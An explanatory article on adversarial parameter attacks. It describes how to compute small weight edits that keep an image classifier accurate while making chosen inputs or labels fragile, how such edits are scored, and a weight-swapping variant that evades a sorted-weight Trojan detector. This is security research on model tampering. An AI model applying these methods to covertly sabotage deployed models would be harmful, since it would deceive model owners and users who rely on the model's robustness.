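# Weight changes that make a neural network fragile on one chosen input or label

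## What does it mean to make one input fragile by changing the weights?

A neural network classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of labels. Its answers depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the network labels most examples correctly. Someone who can edit the weights after training can sabotage the network by making it give wrong answers. A subtler edit leaves the answers unchanged but makes them fragile. The network still labels a certain photograph correctly, but a change to the photograph too small for a person to see now changes the label. *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Wang and Gao, 2022) calls such edited weights adversarial parameters. The edit can target every input, all inputs with one label, or a single chosen input.

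### From pixels to a margin

The networks are stacks of layers. The first layer takes the input as a list of numbers between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, the list has 3,072 entries, one for each of three colours at each pixel. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a matrix of weights and adds a list of constants (the biases). Every layer except the last then applies a ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so layer l computes xₗ = ReLU(Wₗxₗ₋₁ + bₗ). The last layer produces one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

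The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a picture of a cat scores 5.1 for cat, 3.9 for dog and less for everything else, its margin is 1.2. A positive margin means the network classifies the picture correctly. The margin alone is a poor guide to safety, because how fast it falls when the pixels change matters just as much.

### Adversarial examples

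Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that they could change a network's prediction at will by making an imperceptible, carefully chosen change to an image. They named the altered images adversarial examples. In the standard illustration, reproduced in the survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a network labels a slightly altered image of a panda a gibbon. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still opens with a panda and nearly the same definition. Strictly, an adversarial example is an input changed by at most a small amount ε that the network misclassifies although it classifies the original correctly.

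Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear way in which networks respond to their inputs. Suppose the margin were a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values, with every weight equal to 0.02 or −0.02. Shifting each value by 8/255, about 0.03, in whichever direction lowers the margin would reduce it by roughly 1.9, more than the cat's whole margin of 1.2. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the margin by about 0.03. Many tiny changes do add up in this way, but whether linearity is the main cause of adversarial examples is disputed. Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, saw a consensus forming around poor generalisation instead.

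Fragility is measured against small changes to the input, usually defined as changes of at most ε to any single pixel value. The images within this limit form the ball of radius ε around the original, which is geometrically a cube because each pixel value can change independently. Yu and colleagues ran their tests at ε = 8/255, or eight steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. An image's robustness radius is the largest ε for which the network classifies every image in the ball correctly, or zero if it already gets the original wrong. For a collection of images, the corresponding measure is adversarial accuracy, the share that the network still classifies correctly after the worst change a search can find within ε.

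### Searching the ball, and training against the search

The word "search" matters in that definition. Nobody can check every image in a ball with 3,072 dimensions, and for most networks an exact robustness radius is out of reach. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the yardstick of the field. PGD starts from a random point in the ball. It computes the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the network does worse on the correct label, with respect to every pixel value. It then moves each value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, and repeats:

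x′ ← project( x′ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss) )

The weights stay fixed throughout; only the image moves.

A network's measured adversarial accuracy depends on how thoroughly one searches for adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8 brightness levels and measured 56.1% accuracy after a single gradient step, 50.0% after seven PGD steps and 45.8% after twenty. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper bound, since a stronger search might find examples that a weaker one missed. Finding an adversarial example proves that an image is fragile, but failing to find one is only evidence that it is robust. That evidence is fairly strong for PGD. When Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss could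 still exist.

Ordinary training gives very little protection against any of this. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained in the ordinary way on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, got 99.2% of test images right, and 6.4% once they had altered each image with a single gradient step. Their remedy was adversarial training. For each batch of training images, PGD first attacks the current network; the weight update then lowers the loss on the attacked images in place of the originals. Written as one problem, with θ for the weights and δ for the change to the input, training looks for

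min over θ of the average, over training images, of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ) ]

On MNIST, this method brought accuracy under the strongest PGD search to 89.3%. On CIFAR-10, it gave the 45.8% above, but accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the wider of the two architectures after ordinary training. These figures are from 2017. In 2019, Dong, Fu and colleagues compared 16 models under 15 attacks in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* and found the adversarially trained ones the most robust. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues still organized their account of the field around the same min-max formula.

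Yu and colleagues attacked adversarially trained networks, which had robustness to lose. Adversarial training updates the weights to lower the loss at the worst point in a ball around an input, so a different update can raise that loss.

### What a weight change can do to one image

Suppose a network at first assigns the label "cat" to every image in the ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 picture of a cat. An attacker who edits the weights can produce quite different results.

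| Result of the edit | The cat picture itself | Some picture within ε of it | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | wrong label | wrong label | unchanged, if the attacker takes care |
| One fragile input | correct label | wrong label | unchanged, if the attacker takes care |
| Every input fragile | correct label | wrong label | correct label, with a wrong label close by |

The decision boundary is the surface on which the margin is zero. An attacker can force a wrong answer by pushing this boundary past the centre of the ball, or make the cat fragile by pushing it into the ball but stopping short of the centre. Making a single input fragile in this way is a single-sample attack. A single-label attack makes all cats fragile while trying to leave dogs and lorries unaffected, and a whole-distribution attack makes every input fragile.

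A weight change can leave the margin at one input the same while lowering it at nearby inputs, as an example with two pixels shows. Suppose an image has pixel values 0.6 and 0.2, and the margin is 2 times the first value minus 1 times the second, which makes 1.0. If an attacker can change each value by at most ε = 0.1, the worst attack lowers the first to 0.5 and raises the second to 0.3, and the margin is still 0.7. Suppose the weights then change from 2 and −1 to 4 and −7. The margin at the original image is still 2.4 − 1.4 = 1.0, but at the altered image it is 2.0 − 2.1 = −0.1, so the answer is wrong. The robustness radius has dropped from about 0.33 to 0.09. This happens because the added weights, 2 and −6, cancel on the original image (2 × 0.6 = 6 × 0.2) but not on its neighbours.

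They also fail to cancel on most other images. An image with both pixel values at 0.5 had a margin of 0.5 before the edit and has −1.5 after it, so the network now misclassifies it even though the image is unchanged. Preserving the protected inputs (those whose correct answers and robustness the attacker wants to keep) is therefore a separate requirement, and it is harder to meet than breaking the target. The toy edit is also enormous relative to the original weights. In real networks, much smaller edits can add up across thousands of pixel values and hidden units.

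### A threat in two steps

After someone changes the weights, the network still labels the chosen picture correctly. The error appears only when someone, possibly a different person, later submits a slightly modified version of that picture.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a closely related threat, in which a bank hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on held-out applications and finds its accuracy satisfactory. The company then secretly sells applicants a way to get approved by altering the last few bits of the requested amount. This backdoor is more powerful than a single fragile input because it works on any application, but only the holder of a secret key can find the right alteration. By contrast, anyone who runs PGD on a fragile input may find the flaw, including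 the owner, if the owner happens to test that input.

*A Tale of Evil Twins* (Pang, Ji and colleagues, 2019) examines attacks that alter both the input, which risks somebody noticing the changed image, and the model, which risks wrong answers on other inputs. Small changes to both carried less overall risk than changing either alone. On a set of traffic-sign images, the combined attack could move the picture by a twentieth of the distance that an input-only attack needs, and this removed nearly half of the side effects of a weights-only attack. The absolute improvement was slight, because the weights-only attack lowered accuracy on that set by only 0.27%. The method also had no term that kept the unmodified target image correctly classified, and it counted side effects only as changed answers on other images, without measuring those images' robustness.

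The steps require quite different things of the attacker. Changing the weights takes what the US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls "model control". The attacker must be able to write to the weights, and must also know them and the architecture to compute which edits lower robustness. The attacker also needs the chosen image and its correct label. Yu and colleagues' method for a single image trains only on that image, but an attacker who wants to deliberately protect other images needs labelled examples of those too. The attacker doesn't need the original training set, which makes this a "gray-box" attack in NIST's terms.

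Submitting the modified image requires "testing data control" but can require almost no knowledge of the network. In Yu and colleagues' proof for one input, the attacker first picks a direction of pixel change and then builds the weight edit around it. The adversarial example is therefore ready in advance, and an accomplice with no other access to the network could submit it. Someone without the finished image can run PGD on a copy of the edited weights. The search is slower but still possible with query access alone, and Dong and colleagues tested several methods that use only a network's output scores or only its predicted labels.

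The submitter needs to control the exact pixel values that reach the network. A second photograph of the same cat will almost always differ from the first by more than 8/255 in at least one pixel value, so it lies outside the ball that the attacker prepared. The single-sample attack therefore threatens systems that accept files more than systems that take input from a camera. A single-label attack is less restricted, since the submitter can use any image of a cat.

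### Where the idea came from

Earlier attacks on weights mostly aimed to cause wrong answers. Liu and colleagues showed that editing weights, which they called a fault injection attack, could make a network misclassify one given input, and later researchers did this to several inputs while the rest kept their labels. Tanay and colleagues had also targeted robustness before 2022. They edited the first layer of a network that reads house numbers so that test accuracy stayed at 92.0% while the median change needed to fool it, measured as straight-line distance, fell from 1.5 to 0.067. That edit weakened the network in general and did not limit how much each weight could change. In 2022, Yu, Wang and Gao defined the attack as reducing robustness while preserving accuracy, limited the change to every weight, and added versions for one input and one label. In the conference paper of the same title,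 Yu, Wang and Gao (2023) gave stealth as the motive, since forcing wrong answers lowers accuracy and the user could notice. That argument is stronger for a whole label than for one image, because one extra error among CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images would lower accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

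## How are the attacks defined and scored?

Yu and colleagues defined four attacks on a network's weights and scored each by its adversarial rate, which runs from 0 for a failed attack to 1 for a perfect one. The rate combines retention factors, the fractions of the original accuracy or robustness that remain after the attack. A successful attack keeps some of these factors close to 1 and brings the others close to 0.

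The weight budget δ limits how much any one weight may change, but the score does not include the size of the edit. (In the adversarial training formula above, δ stood for a change to the input.) In the experiments, δ is a fraction of each weight's size, so at δ = 0.02 a weight of 0.5 can change by at most 0.01, and a weight of zero cannot change at all. Two rates are comparable only at the same δ.

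### Measuring robustness at one input

In symbols, the robustness radius of an input x with correct label c is

R(x) = max { r : the network answers c for every x′ with |x′ − x| ≤ r }

where |x′ − x| is the largest change to any single pixel value.

Yu and colleagues also used an approximate radius, which is much easier to compute:

r(x) = min over l ≠ c of [ F_c(x) − F_l(x) ] / ‖∇F_c(x) − ∇F_l(x)‖₁

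Here F_l is the network's score for label l, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixel values, and ‖ ‖₁ sums the absolute values of a vector's entries. The numerator is the gap an attacker has to close, and the denominator is how fast it closes when every pixel value moves by the same amount in whichever direction shrinks the gap. If another label already scores higher than c, the approximate radius is zero. In the two-pixel example above, the formula gives a radius of 1.0/(2 + 1) ≈ 0.33 before the edit and 1.0/(4 + 7) ≈ 0.09 after it.

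The formula is exact for linear classifiers like the one in that example, where the margin is a weighted sum of the pixels. Real networks are nonlinear, so the gradient at the input may differ greatly from the gradient a short distance away. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derived a radius that is guaranteed to hold for smooth networks. They pick a trial distance, divide the gap by the largest gradient size within that distance, and take the smaller of the quotient and the trial distance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) extended this kind of guarantee to ReLU networks.

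Suppose a margin of 1.0 falls at a rate of 2 per unit of pixel change up to a change of 0.01, and at a rate of 100 beyond it. The true radius is about 0.02 and the guaranteed radius is 0.01, but the approximate radius is 0.5. If the margin instead fell quickly at first and slowly after that, the approximate radius would be too small.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) had earlier used the same quotient as one step of a search. The search moves the image to where the straight-line estimate puts the decision boundary, recomputes the gradient there, and repeats until the label changes, so it ends with an actual adversarial example. Yu and colleagues computed only the first quotient, so their number neither guarantees robustness nor demonstrates its absence.

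The choice of measure can decide whether an attack counts as a success. In the 2022 measurements, the unattacked VGG19, a 19-layer image classifier, had an average approximate radius of 0.077, about four times the 0.019 of the 56-layer ResNet56, but its adversarial accuracy was slightly lower, at 45% against 49%. One attack swapped pairs of weights in ten of ResNet56's weight matrices. Adversarial accuracy fell from 49% to 26%, while the average approximate radius barely moved, from 0.0194 to 0.0193. The attack scores 0.45 when measured by adversarial accuracy and 0 when measured by average approximate radius. Adversarial accuracy is more trustworthy here because an input counts as a loss only when there is an actual adversarial example for it.

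### The four attacks

| Attack | What the attacker keeps | What the attacker breaks | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-distribution | accuracy (γ1) | robustness (γ2) | γ1(1 − γ2) |
| Single-sample | the correct answer on the chosen input (no factor) | robustness at that input (γ) | 1 − γ |
| Single-label | accuracy over all labels (γ1); adversarial accuracy on the other labels (γ2) | adversarial accuracy on the target label (γ3) | γ1γ2(1 − γ3) |
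| Direct | accuracy on the other labels (γ1); adversarial accuracy on the other labels (γ2) | accuracy on the target label (γ3) | γ1γ2(1 − γ3) |

Any factor above 1 is capped at 1. For example, a whole-distribution attack on ResNet56 at δ = 0.10 raised accuracy from 83% to 87% while adversarial accuracy fell from 49% to 1%. The cap lowers this attack's rate from 1.03, which is above the intended maximum of 1, to 0.98.

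Yu and colleagues considered dividing γ1 by γ2 instead, but preferred the product because its best value is 1 and it is easier to read. The ratio can also favor an edit that does more damage to accuracy. An edit that halves accuracy and leaves 1% of the robustness would get a ratio of 50, while one that keeps all the accuracy and leaves 10% of the robustness would get 10. Their products are 0.50 and 0.90, so the product ranks the second edit higher, as would an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

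A product can still be misleadingly high for an attack that merely damages the network. When Yu and colleagues swapped random pairs of weights in eight of VGG19's matrices, the rate was 0.41, but accuracy fell from 80% to 67%. They therefore count an attack as failed if it leaves less than 90% of the original accuracy. However, they did not apply this rule to one weight-swapping attack on ResNet56, which reduced accuracy from 83% to 72%, or 87% of the original. Their results list it with a rate of 0.71 and do not mark it as failed.

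Zero is also too low a baseline, because random changes of up to 10% to each weight scored 0.24 on VGG19 and 0.06 on ResNet56.

### A rate worked through

For the direct attack on VGG19, Yu and colleagues chose label 0, which in CIFAR-10 is aeroplanes. At δ = 0.02, accuracy on the other nine labels was 77%, against 80% for the original network. Adversarial accuracy on those labels was 35%, against 45%. Accuracy on aeroplanes was 11%, against 80%. The rate is

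(77/80) × (35/45) × (1 − 11/80) = 0.963 × 0.778 × 0.863 ≈ 0.65

Most of the shortfall comes from the drop in adversarial accuracy on the other labels. If that accuracy had stayed at 45%, the rate would have been 0.83.

The 80% and 45% in the denominators are averages over all ten labels, not the original values for aeroplanes or for the other nine labels. The definitions of both the single-label and the direct attack use these averages, which causes problems.

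### One average for ten labels

Adversarial training protects some classes much better than others. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method. Its accuracy under PGD attack was 52.1% overall, 71.6% for cars and 25.3% for cats.

An attacker who targets cats in that network and changes nothing gets a single-label rate of 0.51. Accuracy is unchanged, so γ1 = 1. The other nine labels have an average adversarial accuracy of about 55%, above the overall 52.1%, so the cap sets γ2 to 1 as well. But adversarial accuracy on cats is only 25.3%, so γ3 is 25.3/52.1, or 0.49. For cars, the rate understates the attack. An attacker could reduce adversarial accuracy on cars from 71.6% to 52.1%, a drop of more than a quarter, and still score 0. Halving the target's adversarial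 accuracy without changing anything else scores 0.76 on cats and 0.30 on cars.

The direct rate has the same defect in a milder form. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) found in *To be Robust or to be Fair* that an adversarially trained network classified 93% of unmodified car pictures correctly but only 65% of cats, with an average near 85%. An attack that left this network unchanged would still get a direct rate of about 0.2 on cats. The accuracy gaps between classes were much smaller after ordinary training, so the problem is worse for adversarially trained networks, the kind Yu and colleagues attacked.

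Newer networks are still more robust on some classes than on others. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) computed an average guaranteed radius for each class, in straight-line distance, for 17 robust CIFAR-10 models. Cats were the weakest class in 13 of them and cars the strongest in 10. The gap between the best and worst class tended to be larger in the more robust models. But a rate built on ratios depends on the relative gap, which can shrink as robustness improves. Cats had 61% of the average radius in the model with the highest benchmark robustness and 30% in one of the weaker models.

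Dividing each label's result by that label's starting value fixes this, so that an untouched network scores 0. The correction is small for strong attacks, because once accuracy on aeroplanes is down to 1%, dividing by 80% or 90% gives nearly the same score. It matters for weak attacks and for comparing one label with another.

Averaging also hides harm concentrated in one class. If an attack on cats removed all robustness on dog images in Tian and colleagues' network and harmed nothing else, γ2 would still be 0.98. Shah and colleagues report each model's worst class for this reason. Two of the five ImageNet models they tested had a reasonable average guaranteed radius but also had a class whose radius was zero to three decimal places.

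The single-label rate can fail to distinguish fragile answers from wrong ones. Suppose a network has 80% accuracy on each of ten equally common labels, and an edit makes it misclassify every cat but changes nothing else. Overall accuracy drops to 72%, so γ1 is 0.9, γ2 is 1 and γ3 is 0. The rate is 0.9, so the edit just passes the 90% rule, even though it has broken the answers it was meant to preserve. Measuring accuracy on the target label separately would reveal this failure.

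### A stricter score for one input

The single-sample definition has a larger gap because it ignores every input except the chosen one. It requires only that the edited network classify that input correctly and have an adversarial example within ε of it. An edit that makes one input fragile can therefore get the same score as an edit that makes nearly every input fragile. For example, if robustness is measured by whether PGD succeeds at 8/255, the ResNet56 edit that reduced adversarial accuracy from 49% to 1% would score a perfect 1 as an attack on almost any picture that had been robust.

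An earlier definition of an attack on one input did limit changes on other inputs. In *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021) considered an owner who keeps a secret validation set and checks that the network still reproduces its recorded outputs. The attack succeeds if the output on a chosen trigger changes by at least a set amount while the output on every validation input stays within a set tolerance. The tolerance applies to each validation input separately, whereas an average could let a few large changes pass. But the condition doesn't cover nearby inputs, so a validation set of images like the original one in the two-pixel example would pass even though the network had lost most of its robustness around them.

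The formula 1 − γ also doesn't enforce the single-sample definition's one condition, that the edited network still classifies the input correctly. A misclassified input has a radius of zero, so an edit that makes the network misclassify a picture gets a rate of 1. Yu and colleagues checked for this separately, and all 100 pictures in their VGG19 test kept their correct labels.

A stricter score, proposed here and not taken from the literature, would be

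s = k · γ1 · γ2 · (1 − γ3)

- k is 1 if the network still classifies the chosen input correctly, and 0 otherwise.
- γ1 is the retained fraction of accuracy on the protected inputs.
- γ2 is the retained fraction of adversarial accuracy on the protected inputs.
- γ3 is the retained fraction of the robustness radius, or of its estimate, at the chosen input.

Each fraction's denominator is the original value for the same inputs, and the cap at 1 stays. The ruined ResNet56 could now score at most 1/49, or 0.02, on any picture. An edit would score 0.75 if it removed 79% of one picture's approximate radius while accuracy on the protected inputs fell from 83% to 82% and adversarial accuracy fell from 49% to 47%.

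The result depends on the choice of protected inputs. These should be images that the attacker did not use to compute the edit, since an edit can preserve the images it was fitted to and harm the rest. If they have several labels, taking γ2 from the worst-hit label would reveal damage to a single label, such as dogs, that an average could hide. The protected inputs cannot include slightly altered copies of the chosen image, because if x′ is an adversarial example within ε of the chosen cat, every cat image within ε of x′ is fragile too. Only images more than 2ε from the chosen one are certain to be unaffected by this, and at ε = 8/255 two different photographs are almost always that far apart.

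## How are the weight changes computed?

Yu and colleagues find adversarial parameters by training. They start from the finished network and adjust its weights in small gradient steps, as ordinary training does, but they aim for high accuracy together with low adversarial accuracy. They write this goal as one quantity to maximise over all weight settings within the budget:

accuracy / adversarial accuracy

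The problem has two objectives, which makes it hard to solve, so Yu and colleagues' algorithm optimises a ratio instead. The adversarial rate used to score the result, however, is a product.

### Turning the goal into a loss

A tiny weight change usually leaves the number of correct answers unchanged, so accuracy has no useful gradient. Yu and colleagues replace it with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, a probability of 10% gives about 2.3, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

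Each input x has two such losses. The clean loss, L_clean(x), is the loss on x itself. The adversarial loss, L_adv(x), is the loss on the worst altered version of x that PGD finds within ε. (The preprint's formula for L_adv limits how many pixel values may change. This must be a slip for the largest change to any one value, which is the limit in all the experiments.)

### The two phases

The attacker needs a set of labelled inputs T. For the attack on all inputs, Yu and colleagues used 500 images that the network already classified correctly. The first n₁ steps minimise

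− average over T of L_adv(x)

which simply makes the adversarial loss as large as possible. The next n₂ steps minimise

sum over T of L_clean(x) / sum over T of L_adv(x)

High accuracy goes with a low clean loss and low adversarial accuracy with a high adversarial loss, so maximising the original ratio becomes minimising this one. Every step in either phase has the same four parts:

1. Run PGD on each image in T against the current weights, to find its worst altered version.
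2. Compute the loss for the current phase.
3. Move all the weights a short distance α in the direction that lowers this loss: new weights = old weights − α · ∇loss, where the gradient is now with respect to the weights.
4. Clip any weight that has left its budget back to the nearest allowed value.

The step size α shrinks during the run. The budget always limits the total change from the original weight, so a series of small steps cannot add up to a large change.

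Phase one reverses adversarial training by updating the weights to raise the loss on the attacked images. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* describes a defence that uses the same kind of update. During training, it disturbs the weights in whichever way most increases the loss on adversarial examples, to narrow the gap between robustness on training images and robustness on new ones.

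Nothing in phase one protects accuracy. Raising the loss on slightly altered images will often raise it on the originals too, and phase two has to repair that. The gradient of the phase-two loss shows how. Writing C for the summed clean loss and A for the summed adversarial loss,

∇(C/A) = (1/A) · [ ∇C − (C/A) · ∇A ]

A step against this gradient lowers the clean loss with weight 1 and raises the adversarial loss with weight C/A. If PGD finds the highest-loss image in the ball, C/A is at most 1, because the ball includes the unaltered image. If phase one leaves an average clean loss of 1 and an average adversarial loss of 10, for example, C/A is only 0.1. Phase two then mostly restores accuracy, and having the adversarial loss in the denominator makes it less likely to restore robustness as well.

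On VGG19 at δ = 0.10, the finished edit lowered accuracy from 80% to 77% and adversarial accuracy from 45% to 8%. Random changes of up to the same size left adversarial accuracy at 34%. This algorithm has a second phase to prevent severe drops in accuracy, so it doesn't fit the description in *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (Duan, Bai and Yang, 2026) of an "Adversarial Parameter Attack" that causes "severe accuracy drops".

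The losses don't track the counts exactly. Because cross-entropy has no upper limit, the algorithm can keep improving its objective by raising the loss on images that it has already made fragile. If 50 of the 500 images have an adversarial loss of 20 and the other 450 have 0.2, the average is 2.18, but only a tenth of the images are fragile. If all 500 have a loss of 2, the average is lower, but most of them are probably fragile.

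### Errors in the printed algorithm

The update printed in the preprint adds α · ∇loss to the weights when it should subtract it, so following it exactly would not produce this attack. With the plus sign, phase one would lower the adversarial loss, which is ordinary adversarial training, and phase two would make the network less accurate and more robust. The experiments cannot have used the plus sign, because robustness fell in the reported results. The preprint's rule for swapping weights, described below, also selects changes that lower the loss.

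The printed clipping rule also wrongly resets a weight to its original value when a step keeps it within budget. For example, a weight of 0.5 with δ = 0.02 may end anywhere from 0.49 to 0.51. If a step would move it to 0.515, the rule correctly returns 0.51. But if a step would move it to 0.504, the rule should return 0.504, and as printed it returns 0.5. A weight could then only ever be at its original value or one of its two limits, and if the steps were small enough, no weight would ever change.

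Both corrections are simple, and neither affects the idea. Yu and colleagues posted only one version of the preprint, in March 2022, so it still contains the errors.

### Attacking one label

For the targeted attacks, Yu and colleagues use the same procedure with a different loss. They put the terms that should stay low in the numerator and the terms that should rise in the denominator.

| Attack | Above the line (kept low) | Below the line (made high) |
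|---|---|---|
| Whole-distribution | clean loss on all inputs | adversarial loss on all inputs |
| Single-label | clean loss on all inputs, plus adversarial loss on the other labels | adversarial loss on the target label |
| Direct | clean loss and adversarial loss on the other labels | clean loss on the target label |
| Single-sample | clean loss on the chosen input | adversarial loss on the chosen input |

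In symbols, with t for the target label, the single-label loss is

[ Σ over all x in T of L_clean(x) + Σ over x with label ≠ t of L_adv(x) ] / Σ over x with label t of L_adv(x)

If the target is cats, the first sum keeps every unaltered picture correctly classified, including the cats. The second sum keeps dogs and lorries robust, and the denominator makes cats fragile. The preprint's commentary says this loss reduces *accuracy* on the target label, but the formula and the definition of the attack both show that it should say "robustness".

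The loss puts much more weight on breaking the target than on protection at first, but the difference shrinks as the damage grows. Suppose T has 500 images, 50 of them cats, and every image has a clean loss of 0.5 and an adversarial loss of 1.5. The numerator is 250 + 675 = 925 and the denominator is 75. By the earlier gradient formula, raising a cat's adversarial loss has a weight of 925/75, or about 12, compared with 1 for each protective term. Once the cats' average adversarial loss has risen to 15, with everything else unchanged, that weight is down to about 1.2.

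The direct attack uses

Σ over x with label ≠ t of [ L_adv(x) + L_clean(x) ] / Σ over x with label t of L_clean(x)

The clean loss on cats has moved from the numerator to the denominator, so the algorithm now pushes the network towards misclassifying unaltered cat images. It needs to run PGD only on the images whose robustness must be preserved, not on the cats.

The preprint gives one loss for each of these attacks and does not specify a separate phase one. Running the original phase one on all of T would be a poor start because it would attack the robustness of the labels the attacker wants to spare. A natural adaptation is to restrict phase one to images of the target label.

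### Attacking one input

The single-sample attack needs no new formula. Yu and colleagues run the original algorithm with a training set that contains only the chosen input x₀. Phase one raises L_adv(x₀), and phase two minimises

L_clean(x₀) / L_adv(x₀)

The clean loss is in the numerator to keep the chosen picture correctly classified, but this does not guarantee it. A clean loss of 0.1 with an adversarial loss of 1 gives the same ratio, 0.1, as a clean loss of 2 with an adversarial loss of 20. The network gives the correct label a probability of 90% in the first case but only 14% in the second, where it probably misclassifies the picture. An attacker therefore has to check the classification afterwards, as Yu and colleagues did. A clean loss below 0.69 guarantees that it is correct, because the correct label then has a probability above one half.

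Like the single-sample score, this loss has no term for other inputs, so only the weight budget limits how much the changes affect them. Small changes fitted to one picture may have little effect on others, but the algorithm does not optimize for this.

The single-label loss shows what the missing terms would look like. Let P be a set of protected inputs. The general form is

[ L_clean(x₀) + a · (average over P of L_clean) + b · (average over P of L_adv) ] / L_adv(x₀)

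where a and b are positive numbers that set how much protection counts. Yu and colleagues did not use this loss for a single input. The a term keeps the answers on P correct, and the b term keeps those answers robust. With b = 0, the attacker could preserve every answer on P and still leave all of those images fragile, which for them would be a whole-distribution attack. Phase one would need the same two terms, or it would do unrestrained damage for phase two to undo.

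The b term takes more computation than the a term. At each weight update, the a term needs one gradient computation per protected image. The b term also needs a new PGD search, which adds about ten gradient computations per image if the search has ten steps. Both terms are penalties, so the algorithm can still harm P if the gain at x₀ is large enough. Linear algebra, by contrast, can hold a network's outputs on certain inputs exactly fixed.

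### Swapping weights

Yu and colleagues also describe an attack that changes no weight's value, only its position. It computes the same losses, but it replaces the gradient step with exchanges of two weights within one matrix. The algorithm picks two entries w₁ and w₂ of a matrix at random, and keeps picking until

(g₁ − g₂)(w₁ − w₂) > 0

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the loss with respect to the two weights. It then exchanges them.

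The condition comes from a straight-line estimate. An exchange changes the first weight by w₂ − w₁ and the second by w₁ − w₂, so the loss changes by about

g₁(w₂ − w₁) + g₂(w₁ − w₂) = −(g₁ − g₂)(w₁ − w₂)

which is negative whenever the condition holds. For example, let w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = −0.1, with gradients 2 and 0.5. The condition gives 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so the estimate is that the loss falls by 0.6.

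An exchange may not lower the loss, although Yu and colleagues state that it clearly does. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and in this example the second weight changes by four times its own size and switches sign. The algorithm also makes many exchanges, and their effects can interact.

The variant counts as sparse because it limits how many weights change rather than how far each one moves, but it can still change many weights. In each matrix it attacked, the algorithm swapped a number of pairs equal to 1% of the matrix's entries, with a minimum of 400 pairs for VGG19. The largest convolutional layers of VGG19 have about 2.4 million weights, so 1% is about 24,000 pairs, or up to 47,000 weights. An attacker who can flip only a few bits in memory needs a different kind of search.

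After the exchanges, each matrix holds the same numbers as before. Its mean, spread, largest entry and number of zeros are unchanged, so no values need clipping. The attack also does not alter the network's batch-normalisation layers (which rescale the values passing between layers), whereas the budgeted attack does. But no budget limits the change at a single position, and an entry-by-entry comparison with the original weights would show large differences.

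Some detection methods ignore the positions of the weights. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a detector for networks with hidden backdoors that sorts the weights of each layer and works from the sorted lists. Sorting is reasonable because reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their connections, does not change the function the network computes. Exchanging individual weights within a layer does change the function, but the sorted lists stay the same, so the detector cannot distinguish the edited network from the original.

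The gradient condition helped in different ways on the two networks that Yu and colleagues tested. On VGG19, random exchanges in 16 matrices cut adversarial accuracy to 19%, but also cut accuracy to 57%. Exchanges that met the condition left adversarial accuracy at 22% and accuracy at 74%, so the condition mainly preserved accuracy. On ResNet56, random exchanges in ten matrices lowered adversarial accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the condition accounts for nearly all of the drop to 26% mentioned earlier. Accuracy was only slightly lower with the condition, at 80% compared with 81.5% after random exchanges.

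## Why do such weight changes exist?

Yu and colleagues proved four theorems about when adversarial parameters must exist. All four rely on the kind of cancellation in the two-pixel example, where the weight change has no effect on the inputs whose answers the attacker wants to keep but does affect nearby inputs.

| Theorem | Target | Network | Effect of the weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | one input | one wide hidden layer | an adversarial example within ε of that input |
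| 4.2 | all inputs | one wide hidden layer | adversarial examples for at least half of the inputs |
| 4.3 | one input | many hidden layers | a smaller approximate radius at that input |
| 4.4 | all inputs | many hidden layers | a smaller average margin relative to the average gradient |

In the theorems, the weight budget δ is an absolute amount, so even a weight of zero can change by up to δ.

### One image and one wide layer

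Theorem 4.1 concerns a network with n pixel values as input, one hidden layer of N ReLU units, and an output layer. Suppose the network correctly labels a picture x₀ as a cat, and the attacker wants a nearby picture to score higher as a dog than as a cat. In the proof, the attacker changes only the first weight matrix, which has one row for each hidden unit.

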